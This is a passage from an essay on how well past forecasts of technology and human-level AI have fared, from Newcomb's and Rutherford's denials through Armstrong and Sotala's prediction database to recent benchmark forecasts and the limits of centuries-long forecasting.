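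One event can reverse the ranking of forecasters. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an 11 percent chance of nuclear war within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18 percent. No war happened, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out in 2015. The arrival of human-level AI is also a single event, so it cannot show by itself whose probabilities were reasonable.

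### Famous denials and famous promises

The best-known failures include forecasts that were too optimistic and others that were too pessimistic. Writing in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, the astronomer Simon Newcomb asked whether flight might be one of the problems "with which man can never cope". The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later. Newcomb based his argument on the materials and engines of his day, and he allowed that the twentieth century might discover forces that would carry people between continents. The Wrights succeeded with a light petrol engine and a better understanding of wings and control, without any new force.

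On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he was discussing, which used far more energy than it released. But physicists discovered another method, nuclear fission, in 1938, and a team in Chicago started the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

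Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made the opposite mistake. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", but in 1985 they still could not. In 1957 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, after forty years rather than ten.

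These stories show that eminent scientists can be badly wrong about their own or neighbouring subjects, but not how often they are. Suppose scientists had declared 1,000 things impossible and 50 of them later happened. The error rate would be 5 percent, but a collection of famous mistakes would contain only the 50, and its readers would think such denials were worthless. Few people quote the physicists who rejected perpetual motion machines, because nothing surprising followed. To calculate an error rate, researchers need a list of such denials compiled by someone who didn't know the outcomes.

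### Past predictions of human-level AI

In the best-known attempt to go beyond anecdotes about AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it was 15 to 25 years away. Predictions current at the time also looked much like earlier ones that had already failed.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that predictions of AI differ by about a century, so many of them must be wrong, though their distribution may still contain information. Apart from very old ones, earlier and later predictions have fairly similar distributions, which AI Impacts treats as weak evidence that forecasters pay little attention to new developments.

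Repeated predictions that human-level AI is 20 years away are weak evidence of bad forecasting, because a reasonable forecaster might also keep giving the same answer. If AI has the same chance of arriving every year, the expected wait does not shrink as the years pass. Suppose someone in 1965 gave an even chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and others repeated the estimate in 1985 and 2005. Even if the estimate was right each time, there was a one in eight chance that all three periods would pass without success. The lack of success therefore makes the estimate doubtful but does not refute it, though it does refute forecasts that were nearly certain.

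Armstrong and Sotala's published data could not show that experts and non-experts gave similar predictions about AI, because the data did not separate the two groups. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the comparison to a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The dataset is therefore not evidence that experts predict AI no better than anyone else, but the correction doesn't show that they predict it well.

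Published predictions may also be unrepresentative, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. In the 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and most of them thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. His survey included about ten times as many people as had made well-known public predictions before 1980, but Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count it as a single prediction. The popular belief that early researchers all expected quick success therefore comes largely from a few confident people such as Simon.

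*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), a later set of case studies, concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. Because the cases are all famous predictions, they can't be used to measure how common overconfidence is. But they agree with the result researchers got when they scored Kahn and Wiener's complete list of forecasts.

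### Recent forecasts of AI progress

In the 2020s forecasters have often underestimated progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI test results for June 2022. The forecasters expected the best system to solve about 13 percent of competition mathematics problems in one test, but it solved about 50 percent. They were too optimistic about a different test, which measured whether image classifiers could resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

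The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in three-year forecasts. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave about 9 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its current panel was also substantially underestimating progress.

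Simon's prediction was too optimistic, but these results are evidence that forecasts of AI do not always err in that direction. They are weaker evidence that human-level AI will arrive earlier than the panel expects, because each test covers only some abilities. The forecasts also cover a single period of unusually rapid investment, so faster-than-expected progress on several tests may reflect the same surprise.

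### From years to centuries

A good record over months does not show that someone can forecast centuries ahead. In the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament that Tetlock helped lead, most questions closed within six months. According to data published by Open Philanthropy, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance roughly 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. This suggests that their accuracy may decline slowly, but 300 years is almost 300 times as long as 375 days.

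Long-range forecasts also fail for different reasons than short-range ones. Over six months, most institutions and technologies stay the same, and a good forecaster notices the few that may change. Over 300 years, structural breaks are much more likely, like the fall in birth rates that made von Foerster's population forecast for 2026 fail. Forecasters can learn from the results of hundreds of short-range questions in a few years, but they won't live to see the result of a question that takes a century to resolve.

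Kahn and Wiener's list had a 45 percent success rate by 2000, 33 years after the forecast. Three assumptions about the failures fit this result but lead to different long-run forecasts. If each remaining innovation kept the same yearly chance of arriving, the success rate would reach 84 percent within a century of the forecast and more than 99 percent within three centuries. If the failures instead count as evidence that the remaining goals are hard, as in Davidson's method, the rates would be 71 and 88 percent. If most of the failures were things that people will never build or want, the rate may stay near 45 percent.

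The record therefore supports wide ranges. When Kahn and Wiener called an innovation "very likely" within a third of a century, the actual chance was close to even, and a forecaster who feels equally sure about human-level AI should expect to be overconfident too. Someone who is sure that it will not arrive for centuries should be just as cautious, because a new discovery can remove an obstacle within a decade, as Rutherford's mistake shows. Forecasters can also reasonably trust a forecast's direction more than its date, especially in computing, where steady trends have helped them for decades.

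No forecasting method has passed a test over centuries. The scored collections of forecasts reach about 30 years ahead, and only a few predictions, such as Asimov's for 2014, reach 50. To test a method over 300 years, researchers would need a large set of precise forecasts from the 1720s, with probabilities, and nobody has found one. Boyle's wishes are older, but he gave no dates or probabilities. They can show which hopes people later fulfilled, but not whether anyone could have predicted when.
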